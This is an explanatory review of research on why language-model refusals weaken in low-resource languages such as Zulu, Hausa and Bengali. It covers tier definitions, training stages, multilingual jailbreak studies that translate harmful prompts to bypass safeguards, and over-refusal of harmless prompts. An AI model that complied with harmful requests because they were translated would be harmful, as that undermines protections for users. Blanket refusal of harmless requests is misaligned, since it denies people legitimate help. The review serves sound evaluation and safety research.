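# Why AI safety behaviour weakens in low-resource languages, and what data can repair it

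## Low-resource languages and how models are trained to be safe

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn most of what they know by predicting text from the web. Their developers then train them further to follow instructions and behave safely, which means refusing to help with serious harm, answering truthfully, and doing both even when a user tries to get round the safeguards. Most of the examples in this further training are in English and a few other languages. Since 2023 researchers have tested how models respond to users writing in languages with much less text online, such as Zulu or Yoruba. In many models the safeguards weaken, sometimes badly. In some recent models they barely weaken, and a few models refuse more reliably in such a language than in English. The apparent size of the problem, and the data that might fix it, depend a good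 deal on which languages count as low-resource and on where in training the safe behaviour comes from.

### What makes a language low-resource

In natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds software for human language, a low-resource language is one with little digital text, few labelled datasets and few tools such as spellcheckers or translation systems. In a labelled dataset, someone has marked each item with a category or a correct answer. The definition doesn't depend on the number of speakers. Massoud and Ahmadi (2026), in *ABAQUS*, went through the titles and abstracts of some 80,000 NLP papers and found the term "low-resource" applied to 1,073 languages, with between a few hundred and over a billion speakers each.

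*The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) is the usual reference point for classifying languages by how much data they have. It sorts roughly 2,500 languages into six classes, using the number of Wikipedia pages to measure unlabelled text and the number of datasets in two large catalogues, one American and one European, to measure labelled data. It counts whole datasets because the number of items needed varies so much between tasks. A translation system takes millions of sentence pairs, while a question-answering system takes perhaps a hundred thousand questions.

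| Class | Data available in 2020 | Languages | Speakers | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Virtually no unlabelled text | 2,191 | 1.0 billion | Dahalo, Warlpiri |
| 1 | Some text, almost no labelled data | 222 | 1.0 billion | Cherokee, Bhojpuri |
| 2 | A small set of labelled datasets | 19 | 300 million | Zulu, Irish |
| 3 | Strong web presence, too little labelled data | 28 | 1.1 billion | Indonesian, Ukrainian |
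| 4 | Plenty of text, less labelled data than class 5 | 18 | 1.6 billion | Russian, Korean |
| 5 | The most of both | 7 | 2.5 billion | English, Japanese |

The number of people who speak a language is only a loose guide to how well resourced it is. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) lists Yoruba, with about 47 million speakers, in class 2 and Belarusian, with about 5 million, in class 3. Tajik and Bashkir are both in class 1, although Tajik has roughly eight times as many speakers. Massoud and Ahmadi score 8,168 languages from 0 to 100 on six kinds of resource, and the rank correlation between that score and speaker numbers is 0.46. Basque and Welsh score far higher than their size would suggest because institutions and volunteers have worked on them for years. *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (Occhini,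 Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues, 2026) counted the models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, and found as many for Breton (about 200,000 speakers) as for Igbo (about 31 million). Some of the mismatch comes from how data is labelled. Malay scores only 24 in the ABAQUS index, largely because NLP researchers file most data from the Malay-Indonesian continuum under the code for Indonesian.

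The 2020 classes still rank languages fairly well. When Massoud and Ahmadi compared pairs of languages from different classes, the one in the higher class had the higher score 96% of the time. The classes are much less useful for comparing languages within a class, because class 0 alone now ranges from languages with nothing at all to languages scoring 60. The benchmark paper *M-GATE* (2026) treats the classes as outdated because they predate GPT-4 and underrate several languages whose digital position has changed since. It relies mainly on digital tools, institutional support and share of web pages instead.

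Other researchers use "low-resource" to mean more than a lack of data. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) analyses how 150 papers used the term. The most common criterion was a lack of labelled data, but papers also cited a language's political and economic standing, the supply of speakers, linguists and devices, missing tools and grammars, and how much say the community has in what gets built. A language can do well on one criterion and poorly on another. Cherokee and Kalaallisut are both class 1, but Kalaallisut is the official language of Greenland and has about 50,000 speakers, while Cherokee is endangered and has about 2,000. Cherokee nevertheless has better digital support.

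Safety studies mostly settle for a simple cutoff, and they choose different ones. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, used each language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages: above 1% is high-resource, 0.1% to 1% medium, and anything less low. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), which appeared in the same month, uses the Joshi classes, with 0 to 2 as low, 3 as mid and 4 to 5 as high. *LinguaLIFT* (2024), a paper on reasoning, takes the share of a model's own pretraining data and sets the bar for "low" at under 0.005%. Four widely spoken languages come out like this:

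| Study | Hindi | Arabic | Thai | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | medium | medium | medium | low |
| *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* | high | high | mid | mid |
| *LinguaLIFT* | low | low | low | low |

Even papers that use the same Joshi classes define "low-resource" differently. *MLAIRE* (2026) applies the term only up to class 2, while *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) places most low-resource languages in classes 0 to 3, which include Belarusian's class.

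A language's tier can also change over time. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, applied Deng's thresholds to a crawl from November 2024, and Bengali rose to medium and Indonesian to high. Bengali's move matters because it was the language in which Deng and colleagues got the most unsafe answers from ChatGPT. If one moves it up a tier and recomputes their averages, ChatGPT gives about 16% unsafe answers in medium-resource languages and about 8% in low-resource ones, the reverse of the published order. For GPT-4 the order stays the same. Deng's original placement was reasonable for models of 2023, but with only three languages in a tier, one borderline language can determine the result, so a tier average is of little use unless the languages in it are named.

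Common Crawl's web share figures also cover only HTML pages, and they are missing for most of the world's 7,000 or so languages because the language detector behind them can identify only 160.

### Where safety enters a model

Models are trained in stages, starting with **pretraining**, in which they learn to predict the next piece of text across an enormous corpus. They gain nearly all of their ability in any language at this stage, along with whatever they know about poisons or fraud. A few languages dominate the corpus, with about 90% of Common Crawl text coming from just twenty, according to *BYOL* (Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2026). Developers can remove some harmful material before pretraining, but predicting web text does little to teach a model when to refuse.

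**Supervised fine-tuning** (SFT) comes next. The developer collects requests paired with good answers, written by people or by another model, and trains the model to imitate the answers. Some of the requests are harmful, and the answers to those are refusals.

**Preference training** then uses pairs of answers to the same request, one marked better and one worse. A refusal is the better answer to a request for help with a burglary, but the worse answer to a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first trains a separate reward model to predict which answer people would prefer, then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model on the pairs directly. Either way, the model learns only from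 pairs in the languages that people chose to include, and has to generalise to the rest.

The last safeguard is the **filter**, or guard model, a separate classifier that screens the user's request, the model's answer or both. A filter has its own training data, so it may cover different languages from the chatbot it protects. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites one filter that covers 17 languages (PolyGuard) and one that covers 119 (Qwen3Guard), and notes that the multilingual data for such filters relies heavily on machine translation from English.

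Deng and colleagues worry that a model learns dozens of languages in pretraining, but that the later safety training, mostly in English, does not properly regulate what it can do in them.

### Refusal, compliance and honesty

A model's refusal rate is the share of requests it declines. It should be high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones, so a single figure for both would be meaningless. The compliance rate is the share of harmful requests that the model answers, which Ivanova computes as one minus the refusal rate. Deng and colleagues instead sort answers into safe, unsafe and invalid (irrelevant or incoherent). These methods differ most in languages the model writes badly, because a garbled reply that contains no refusal counts as compliance under Ivanova's definition but as invalid under Deng's, so it doesn't add to the unsafe rate.

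Over-refusal is declining a harmless request. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) measures it with "harmless twins", which are safe requests that closely resemble harmful ones. In its tests, attacks on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b almost never succeeded, but the model also refused harmless twins at a high rate in every language. A low rate of compliance with harmful requests is therefore weak evidence of good safety training on its own, since a model that refused everything would score perfectly.

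Honesty is harder to define. In studies across languages, it usually means not giving false answers and avoiding sycophancy, which is agreeing with a user who is wrong. Strictly, a false answer is dishonest only if the model has access to the correct answer but gives a different one. Most multilingual tests cannot distinguish such dishonesty from ignorance, which is likely to be more common in languages with little text.

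### Three kinds of data

"More data" for a language can mean general text, instruction and chat data, or safety-labelled data. A model learns the language from general text, such as news, Wikipedia pages and forum posts. It learns to respond usefully from instruction and chat data, which pairs requests with good answers. *EuroAlpaca* (2026), for example, offers near-parallel instruction sets in 50 European languages and regional varieties, including Faroese and Friulian. Safety-labelled data consists of requests or answers that someone has marked as harmful or harmless, sometimes with a model refusal or a preferred answer attached. Developers need it to train and test refusals and filters. Deng and colleagues' MultiJail is a small test set of this type, with 315 harmful English prompts that native speakers translated into nine other languages.

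A language can have a fair amount of one kind of training data and almost none of another. Zamir and colleagues built models for Chichewa, a major language of Malawi, and for Māori, both of which fall in their low-resource band of 5 million to 2 billion words of web text. For general text, they cleaned up what the web had and added machine translations of English pages. Most low-resource languages don't have enough instruction data written by native speakers, so they used what existed and translated the rest. They merged the weights of each new model with those of the general model it was built from, and relied on this step, rather than separate safety training, to preserve the general model's safe behaviour. The merged models did about 12% better on average than strong multilingual models across 12 benchmarks. That is a real gain, but fluency doesn't predict whether a model will refuse harmful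 requests, so refusals would have to be tested in each language.

### How much research there is

Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) give the fullest count of papers in the field in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*. They collected nearly 300 publications from Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) conferences and workshops between 2020 and 2024 whose abstracts contained "safe" or "safety", and read them by hand. They dropped 28% as unrelated to language model safety. Among the rest, papers on English alone grew from 6 in 2020 to 118 in 2024, while papers on another language or on several languages grew from 1 to 35. Although the gap in numbers widened, the second group's share of each year's total varied between 14% and 27% with no clear trend, so the imbalance seems to have persisted more than it has worsened.

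Chinese, the second most studied language, appeared about a tenth as often as English. Smaller languages mostly appeared in large comparisons. Afrikaans, for example, featured in only one paper, alongside some 30 other languages. Half of the English-only papers never named English as the language studied. The survey ends in 2024 and misses work published elsewhere, such as the paper Deng and colleagues presented at a machine-learning conference.

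Yong and colleagues also looked at what developers disclose. Of 24 top-ranking models that came with a technical report, 20 supported many languages, but only 5 reports described safety training and adversarial testing in several languages. Developers may do more than they report.

Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) reviewed the existing research in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*. They followed PRISMA, a standard protocol for systematic reviews, and narrowed about 1,500 search results to 50 studies, using a language model for part of the screening and checking its exclusions afterwards. They concluded that safety training carries over poorly from English to languages with little data. The most common explanation in the studies is that pretraining includes too little text in these languages. The reviewers also point to a shortage of preference data in the languages themselves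 and to tests that rely on translated English prompts, since translation can lose or distort the original harm. African languages have notably fewer safety benchmarks than those of South and Southeast Asia.

The review's conclusion draws on tests of models as old as GPT-3.5, so it describes a pattern across the literature and is no substitute for testing a current model. The review also covers only studies published in English and indexed in major databases, so it may well miss local publications in or about the languages concerned.

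## How often models comply with harmful requests in different languages

The first widely cited measurements date from 2023 and concern two OpenAI systems, GPT-4 and ChatGPT. For *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, three researchers at Brown University took 520 harmful instructions from AdvBench, an English test set, ran them through Google Translate into twelve languages and sent them to the June 2023 version of GPT-4. They translated the answers back and sorted them by hand. Either the model engaged with the request, or it refused, or its answer was unclear, meaning nonsensical or beside the point. The results for English and seven of the other languages were:

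| Language | Resource level in the paper | Complied | Refused | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | (baseline) | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| Hindi | high | 7% | 92% | 2% |
| Ukrainian | mid | 2% | 96% | 2% |
| Bengali | mid | 13% | 81% | 6% |
| Scots Gaelic | low | 43% | 45% | 12% |
| Zulu | low | 53% | 17% | 30% |
| Hmong | low | 29% | 5% | 67% |
| Guarani | low | 16% | 18% | 66% |

The paper's best-known figure, 79% compliance in low-resource languages, combines the last four rows. It counts a prompt if GPT-4 complied in at least one of the four languages, so it measures how often an attacker who tries all four would succeed. Someone writing in only one of them would have got a harmful answer between 16% and 53% of the time, depending on the language, or 35% on average. The same combined measure gives 22% for the four mid-resource languages and 11% for the four high-resource ones, so the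 gap is large either way.

Guarani has the lowest compliance rate of the four, but GPT-4 refused only 18% of the Guarani prompts. Most of its answers were unclear, often just identifying the language or translating the request into English. Excluding unclear answers, GPT-4 complied with 47% of the Guarani prompts and 86% of the Hmong prompts, compared with 14% in Bengali. The low compliance rates for Guarani and Hmong are therefore probably due more to the model's poor command of the languages than to its safety training.

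Deng and colleagues found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 were about three times as likely to produce harmful content in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. When they combined multilingual prompts with malicious instructions, 81% of ChatGPT's responses and 41% of GPT-4's were unsafe. OpenAI has since replaced both models, so these figures are a historical baseline and a poor guide to current systems.

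### Prompts that the same model handles safely in English

The broadest recent test covers ten widely deployed models in English and 78 low-resource languages. Migone (2026), in *Global Security Blind Spots*, considers only the prompts that a model answered safely in English, and measures how often the same model gave an unsafe answer to the translation:

bypass rate = (prompts answered safely in English but unsafely in the other language) ÷ (all prompts answered safely in English)

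The mean rate of unsafe answers was between 21.9% and 44.4%, depending on the model. This rate excludes requests that also got unsafe answers in English, because those failures would otherwise look like effects of translation.

A bypass rate is usually higher than the plain difference between a model's unsafe rates in two languages. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 prompts safely in English, but answers 24 of those 80 unsafely in Hausa. Its bypass rate is 30%. If it also answers 10 of the other 20 prompts safely in Hausa, its unsafe answers rise from 20 to 34, a difference of only 14 points. The bypass rate measures how often an attacker can succeed by translating a prompt that failed in English, while the plain difference is closer to what matters for a Hausa speaker.

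Migone computed the bypass rate under three conditioning schemes, and nine of the ten models changed rank between them, although the responses were the same. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose there are 60 easy prompts and 40 hard ones. Model X answers all 100 safely in English but fails in Hausa on 6 of the easy prompts and 24 of the hard ones, so its bypass rate is 30%. Model Y fails on every hard prompt in English, so only the 60 easy ones count. It fails on 12 of those in Hausa, which gives it a bypass rate of 20% and makes it look safer than X. But if we compare the models only on the 60 prompts that both handle safely in English, X fails on 10% and Y on 20%, so X looks safer. When each model is scored on the prompts it handled safely in English, a model that does better in English is scored on harder prompts. The range across the ten models is therefore more informative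 than any model's rank.

Bypasses were concentrated in certain language families, and the pattern was broadly similar across models. This shared ordering of languages is hard to interpret because it is confounded with translation failures. The differences between models are better supported, as they remained under every control that Migone applied.

The study grew out of work at Welo Data, a data vendor and division of Welocalize (Welo Data, 2026). The company's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025) describes how the ten-model test used existing English datasets, translated by commercial machine translation with human checks on samples. The test produced over 210,000 answers, or about 266 prompts per model and language, and an automated grader scored them. The odds of an unsafe answer were 60% to 90% higher in Niger-Congo and Nilo-Saharan languages than in low-resource Indo-European ones.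 The increase in the unsafe rate itself is smaller. If the rate in the Indo-European languages were 30%, for example, it would be roughly 41% to 45% in the other two families. Word order, the only grammatical feature in the analysis, made no meaningful difference.

Welo Data also groups the ten models, which it does not name, by how much their overall unsafe rate rose outside English. The rise was 20 to 25 percentage points in the worst group, about 15 in the next and 6 to 9 in another. It was under 6 points in the last group, but only because those models often gave unsafe answers in every language, including English. A small gap therefore suggests a model is safe only if its English rate is also low. Welo Data sells multilingual evaluations, so it has an interest in finding a large problem. Its data are still useful, but independent replication would make them more convincing.

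### One small model in several tests

Much of the other evidence concerns Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model that Meta released in 2024. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) reports that it refused 97.5% of harmful prompts in English, 80.6% in Bengali and 69.5% in Turkish. Turkish has much more digital text than Bengali, so the amount of data in a language can't fully explain these differences. On the same test, Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size from the Chinese company Alibaba, refused harmful prompts at nearly the same rate in every language. However, it also refused 6.4% of harmless prompts in English and between 13.0% and 23.7% in the eleven other languages.

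*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a smaller gap for Llama-3.1-8B. The model gave no unsafe answers to 75 harmful prompts in English, and 5 to 8 in each of Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, or 35 out of 375 (9.3%) across the five languages. The two papers use different prompts and measure different things, since an answer that isn't a refusal is not necessarily harmful. The sample is also small. A model that gave unsafe answers to as many as 4% of English prompts could still give none in a sample of 75, and the difference between 5 unsafe answers and 8 is too small to rank the five languages. Six of the unsafe Yoruba answers came from prompts that include background context. No Yoruba speaker checked the machine-generated labels.

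The *Note* compares its 9.3% with the 79% for GPT-4 and describes the drop as consistent with two more years of multilingual safety training. The problem may have shrunk, but this comparison is weak evidence that it has. The 79% is the combined rate for four languages, so the single-language rates of 16% to 53% would be a fairer comparison. Even then, the model, the prompts and most of the languages differ.

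*Minionese* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B, which Cohere built for multilingual use. It used 385 harmful prompts and 385 harmless counterparts in 18 languages, grouped into four resource tiers. In all three models, it found a sharp change in safety between the second and third tiers rather than a gradual decline. The models have only 7 to 8 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether larger ones behave the same way. If they do, a developer can't test a few medium-resource languages and extrapolate to lower-resource ones.

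The researchers tried to rule out the problem that makes the Hmong and Guarani figures less reliable. They dropped answers that were very short, contained invalid characters or seemed to be in the wrong language, and nearly all answers passed. These checks catch malformed text but not well-formed answers that are useless or irrelevant, so some of the remaining "successes" may be harmless.

Llama-3.1-8B also did badly on a test of how models respond to children. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026) scored answers in English, Mandarin, Hindi and Urdu on five qualities, including safety, emotional support and setting boundaries. In Urdu, the scores of Llama-3.1-8B and the smaller Llama-3.2-3B dropped sharply on all five. Their scores also fell in Hindi, where stronger models such as Gemma-4-31B and Claude Haiku 4.5 were steadier. A child who asks the Llama models about something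 dangerous in Urdu therefore gets a worse answer, even though nobody is trying to misuse them.

### Prompts written in the language itself

Most of these tests use prompts translated from English, which are phrased in ways few people would use. Two recent projects used prompts written directly in the language being tested.

Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, in January 2026 in four languages of Nigeria:

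| Language | Refusal rate (approximate) |
|---|---|
| English | 90% |
| Yoruba | 55% |
| Igbo | 50% |
| Hausa | 40% |
| Igala | 35% |

These numbers are striking for a widely used commercial model, but they aren't a sound measure of the language gap. The English prompts are blunt requests, while the others place the request in a culturally familiar setting, so a difference in refusals could come from the language, the setting or both. Faruna argues that language is the dominant factor, but showing that would require English prompts with the same settings, which the baseline doesn't include. The scoring also inflates the gap. A program counted an answer as a refusal if it contained an English phrase such as "I cannot" or was very short, so a longer refusal written in Igala would count as compliance.

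There are also only 14 prompts per language, so each one accounts for about 7 percentage points. Yoruba and Igbo differ by less than one prompt, and Yoruba and Igala by about three. These differences are weak evidence for Faruna's interpretation that models refuse more often in languages with more text online.

The benchmark's published values for its summary measure also need correcting. Faruna defines "refusal centroid drift" as the share of English refusals that disappear in the other language, or 1 minus the ratio of the two refusal rates. For Igala that is 1 − 35/90, or 0.61. The published value is 0.55, which is the difference between 90% and 35%, and the values for the other three languages contain the same error. The stated formula gives 0.39 for Yoruba, 0.44 for Igbo and 0.56 for Hausa. The solid evidence is more modest. Faruna documents a harmful answer in each of the four languages,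 and none of these answers came in response to the English prompts.

*AlbanianLLMSafety* (Zaghouani, Aldous and Fejzullaj, 2026) provides a much larger set of Albanian prompts but does not test any models on them. Its 2,951 short prompts cover 11 categories, from self-harm and violence to health and academic pressure, and were written in Albanian, then machine-translated into English for reference. The available Albanian results come from translated prompts. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, attack success rates in Albanian range from 0.3% for a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters to 19.5% for Apertus-70B. The Qwen model and gpt-oss are also below 1% in languages such as Amharic and Bengali.

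When someone does run the Albanian set, a single refusal rate would not summarise the results properly, because some prompts are written as if from a malicious user and others as if from a young or vulnerable one. A teenager who mentions hurting himself needs a helpful reply far more than a refusal, so Zaghouani and colleagues count an appropriate redirection as safe. They also point out that the prompts are in Standard Albanian. The set does not systematically cover slang or the Gheg and Tosk dialects, so it may understate the risk in everyday use.

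### The joint tests by national institutes

Governments have run a multilingual test that used far more human checking than most academic studies do. Singapore's AI Safety Institute led it, with partners from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institutes tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B), in ten languages: English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. They translated over 6,000 prompts, had native speakers validate them, and let human judgments override the model judge wherever the two disagreed.

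The gap between English and the other languages was fairly small. The two models were anonymised as Model A and Model B, and each was scored on "acceptability", the share of answers that were both safe and relevant. Model A averaged 85.1% and stayed above 80% in every language, while Model B averaged 73.7% and stayed above 60%. For both models, every language came within about 10% to 15% of English. These figures are not compliance rates, because an irrelevant answer counts as unacceptable even if it is harmless. Annotators saw more gibberish in Farsi, Telugu and Swahili, so part of the shortfall in those languages reflects weak language skills.

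Some large differences do not show in the averages. Both models were weakest against prompts that tried to override their instructions. On these, at least one model scored only about 50% in Swahili, and the same was true in Japanese and Korean, which are well resourced by almost any definition. In Swahili the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points within a category, far more than the typical gap between English and another language. On privacy, both models scored lower in English than in their best other language, by about 8 points for Model A and 14 for Model B. In five languages, including Swahili, Telugu and Malay, the models sometimes gave a warning and then part of the harmful information.

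Canada's institute compared the Cantonese and English answers to each prompt. Cases where only the Cantonese answer was unacceptable were no more common than cases where only the English one was. Cantonese would still have a bypass rate above zero by Migone's measure, which counts only the first kind of case. But the Cantonese test was narrower than the others. It used 148 prompts on privacy and intellectual property, and left out the instruction-overriding prompts on which the models did worst elsewhere.

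### Larger models and what developers report

Both models in the joint test date from 2024. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) compares 14 models, several of them much newer, on 670 prompts in English and on the same number in each of four languages, English included. Another model scores the answers from 0 to 1, where 1 is safest. Eight of the 14 are enough to show the spread:

| Model | English only | All four languages |
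|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Mistral Large | 0.20 | 0.17 |

The second column includes the English prompts, so it understates the gap by a quarter. Gemini 2.5 Flash must have averaged about 0.49 in the three other languages, a drop of 0.16 from English. This is the largest drop among the 14 models and lends some support to Faruna's finding that the model is weaker outside English, though it is much smaller than the 35 to 55 points Faruna reported. Mistral Large barely changes between languages and is unsafe in all of them. DeepSeek V3.2 scores slightly higher on the multilingual set. Similarly, *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) reports that 22 of 61 model configurations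 were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages.

The perfect scores for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 are encouraging, but they leave no room for a gap between languages to show. Harder prompts or languages with less text might still reveal one.

Developers rarely publish their own safety results by language. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published one of the wider tests in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It translated its Chinese and English safety questions into 50 "commonly used" languages, producing 9,330 questions. Without the company's external risk-control system, DeepSeek-V3 earned 75.3% of the possible safety points and R1 earned 74.2%, close to the 75.2% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. DeepSeek labels a language high-risk for a model if the model scores under 60% in it, so a model that averages about 75% could still have several high-risk languages. DeepSeek translated the full question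 set only for the more common languages and a sample of it for the rest, so the scores are least certain for the less common languages, where weaknesses are most likely.

The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the leading developers, acknowledges in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that safety training can degrade in lower-resource languages and in mixed-language prompts. It reports that most benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages, and that safety training outside English is rare and limited to a few high-resource languages. Developers therefore leave out nearly all other languages, including almost all of the roughly 2,400 in Joshi's classes 0 and 1. Even a widely spoken language can be missing from a model's official list. Of the two models that the institutes tested, one officially supports only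 English, and neither lists Cantonese, which has over 85 million native speakers.

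## Telling a safety gap from a fault in the test

When a model complies with more harmful requests in Swahili than in English, weaker safety training is only one possible reason. The translator may have changed the request, the model may have misread it, or the grader may have misjudged the answer. A raw compliance rate does not distinguish between these causes. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues at Stanford University try to separate them.

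### A method from exam marking

They use item response theory, the statistics behind many standardised exams. A candidate may fail a question because the candidate is weak or because the question is hard, and with enough candidates and questions one can estimate both. Here the candidates are language models, the questions are harmful prompts, and a safe answer counts as correct. The estimated chance of a safe answer is

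P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. The last column of the table gives invented values for an example.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| θ | How safe the model is in general | 1 |
| δ | This model's own shift in this language (negative means less safe) | −0.3 |
| β | How hard the prompt is to handle safely, estimated from English | −1 |
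| γ | Extra difficulty of the language, for all models and prompts | 0.2 |
| τ | Extra difficulty of this one prompt in this language, for all models | 0.8 |
| α | How sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones | 1 |

English is the reference language, so δ, γ and τ are zero there. The chance of a safe English answer is σ(1 + 1) = σ(2), or 0.88. In the other language it is σ(0.7 − 0) = σ(0.7), or 0.67. The compliance rate is therefore 12% in English and 33% in the other language, and most of the difference comes from τ. Without τ, the chance of a safe answer in the other language would be σ(1.5), or 0.82. So if a bad translation caused all of τ, correcting it would shrink the gap from 21 points to 6.

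A single answer isn't enough to tell which term is responsible, so the method compares results across models and prompts. If most models do worse on most Swahili prompts, it attributes the difference to γ. If only one model does worse, it attributes the difference to δ, and if most models fail on one particular Swahili prompt, it attributes the failure to τ. To fix the scale, Zhang and colleagues chose 40 "anchor" prompts that seemed equally hard in every language, and assumed that τ is close to zero for most of the others.

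The anchors are a weak point. In a simulation where half the prompts had a gap and every gap ran in the same direction, 60% of the chosen anchors were prompts with a gap. When the gaps ran in a mix of directions similar to that in the real data, the figure was 27%. The fitted model still predicts well. With one language held out entirely, it ranked a safe answer above an unsafe one 87.5% of the time, compared with 70% for a simple guess from each model's average.

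The terms describe where failures occur but not why. A mistranslated prompt and a culturally unfamiliar one both raise τ. If all the Javanese translations were slightly worse than the others, that would mostly raise γ and look like a property of Javanese.

### Models that were least safe in English

Zhang and colleagues tested 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, mostly smaller and cheaper ones such as GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. They ran each model at up to four randomness settings, which gave 61 configurations. Each configuration answered the 315 MultiJail prompts ten times in each of ten languages, and GPT-5.2 graded the resulting 1.9 million answers.

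English was the least safe language in 22 of the 61 configurations, but those 22 come from only three model families. They are all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok, all 4 of DeepSeek and 2 of the 5 for Claude. With each model counted once, at the standard setting, English was least safe for 6 of 16. The effect is large only in Grok, which gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of English prompts and 12.3% of Bengali ones. In Grok's non-reasoning versions, the figures were 35.4% and 18.8%. DeepSeek and Claude gave unsafe answers only about 2% to 4% of the time overall, so their differences between English and other languages are probably small. The GPT models were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese, as expected.

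The reversal doesn't depend on using English as the reference. When each of the other nine languages was the reference instead, between 19 and 22 configurations were still least safe in English. The reversal also appeared in 22 of 53 configurations on XSafety, another multilingual test set, though not in the same ones. Eight more GPT configurations and eight fewer Grok configurations reversed on XSafety than on MultiJail. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the reversal isn't a quirk of Grok on MultiJail, which seems right. It also suggests that whether a particular model is less safe in English depends partly on the prompts.

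### Mistranslated prompts

Deng and colleagues had native speakers translate MultiJail, but the translations still contain errors. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rated 945 of the translations for Zhang and colleagues and found 40 poor or unintelligible and another 66 with noticeable problems, or 11% in all. A Chinese version of a question about drugging someone's drink asks how to drink it secretly. In Bengali, "drugs" became "medicine" in a question about selling drugs to children, and hot-wiring a car became warming it up.

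Errors like these tend to exaggerate the gap. The translation removes the sign of danger, so models engage with the question, and some of their answers count as unsafe. Models answered the Bengali hot-wiring prompt safely only 43% of the time. On average, τ was 0.58 for poorly translated prompts and 0.13 for well-translated ones. Translation errors can also make the gap look smaller, since a garbled prompt may produce a useless answer that a grader marks as safe.

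Across the whole test set, however, translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ. Bad translations were too rare to matter much on average, but six of the 50 largest gaps in the three rated languages involved severe mistranslations, compared with about two expected by chance.

A few outliers can distort a general conclusion. Zhang and colleagues report that the largest gaps cluster in physical harms such as theft and weapons. For theft, this finding depends heavily on the hot-wiring prompt, which accounts for at least 8 of the 18 theft entries among the 100 largest gaps. Without those 8, the average τ for theft drops from 4.0 to about 2.1, slightly below the figure for discrimination. Mistranslation doesn't fully explain this prompt's gaps, because its Thai version is not among the six severe mistranslations and has nearly as large a gap.

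The 1% figure also can't rule out that a language's translations are all somewhat worse than those in other languages, because it comes from comparing prompts within a language. Swahili and Javanese had no ratings from native speakers, only automatic quality scores.

The same problem affects tests unrelated to safety. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) traces a significant portion of models' wrong answers on a human-translated maths test to errors in the translated questions. In one question, "Tuesday" had become "Thursday". The remedy in both cases is to have native speakers check the prompts with the largest gaps before anyone interprets those gaps.

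A faithful translation can still change what a prompt means to its reader. Native speakers examined 30 prompts with perfect translation scores and very large gaps, and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. Some of these mentioned things specific to the United States, such as the FBI or Social Security numbers. In 5 of the 12, the request seemed less threatening, less specific or different in tone in the other language. These mismatches may help explain the gaps, but there is no matching count for well-translated prompts with small gaps. MultiJail has many American references, so those prompts might show mismatches nearly as often.

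### Harmless prompts labelled as harmful

MultiJail is supposed to contain only harmful requests, but GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 English originals (14%) as harmless or mostly harmless. One is a question about how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card details.

The effect of harmless prompts on the gap depends on the scoring. If a model answers such a prompt helpfully in both languages and the grader marks both answers safe, the prompt shrinks the measured gap, so a true difference of 20 points on the harmful prompts would come out as 17 across the full set. But if the grader only looks for refusals, it counts every helpful answer as compliance. A model that refuses harmless prompts in English but answers them in Swahili would then appear to have a safety gap when it actually over-refuses in English. Zhang and colleagues found no significant link between a prompt's ambiguity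 and τ, so harmless prompts probably don't explain their prompt-specific gaps.

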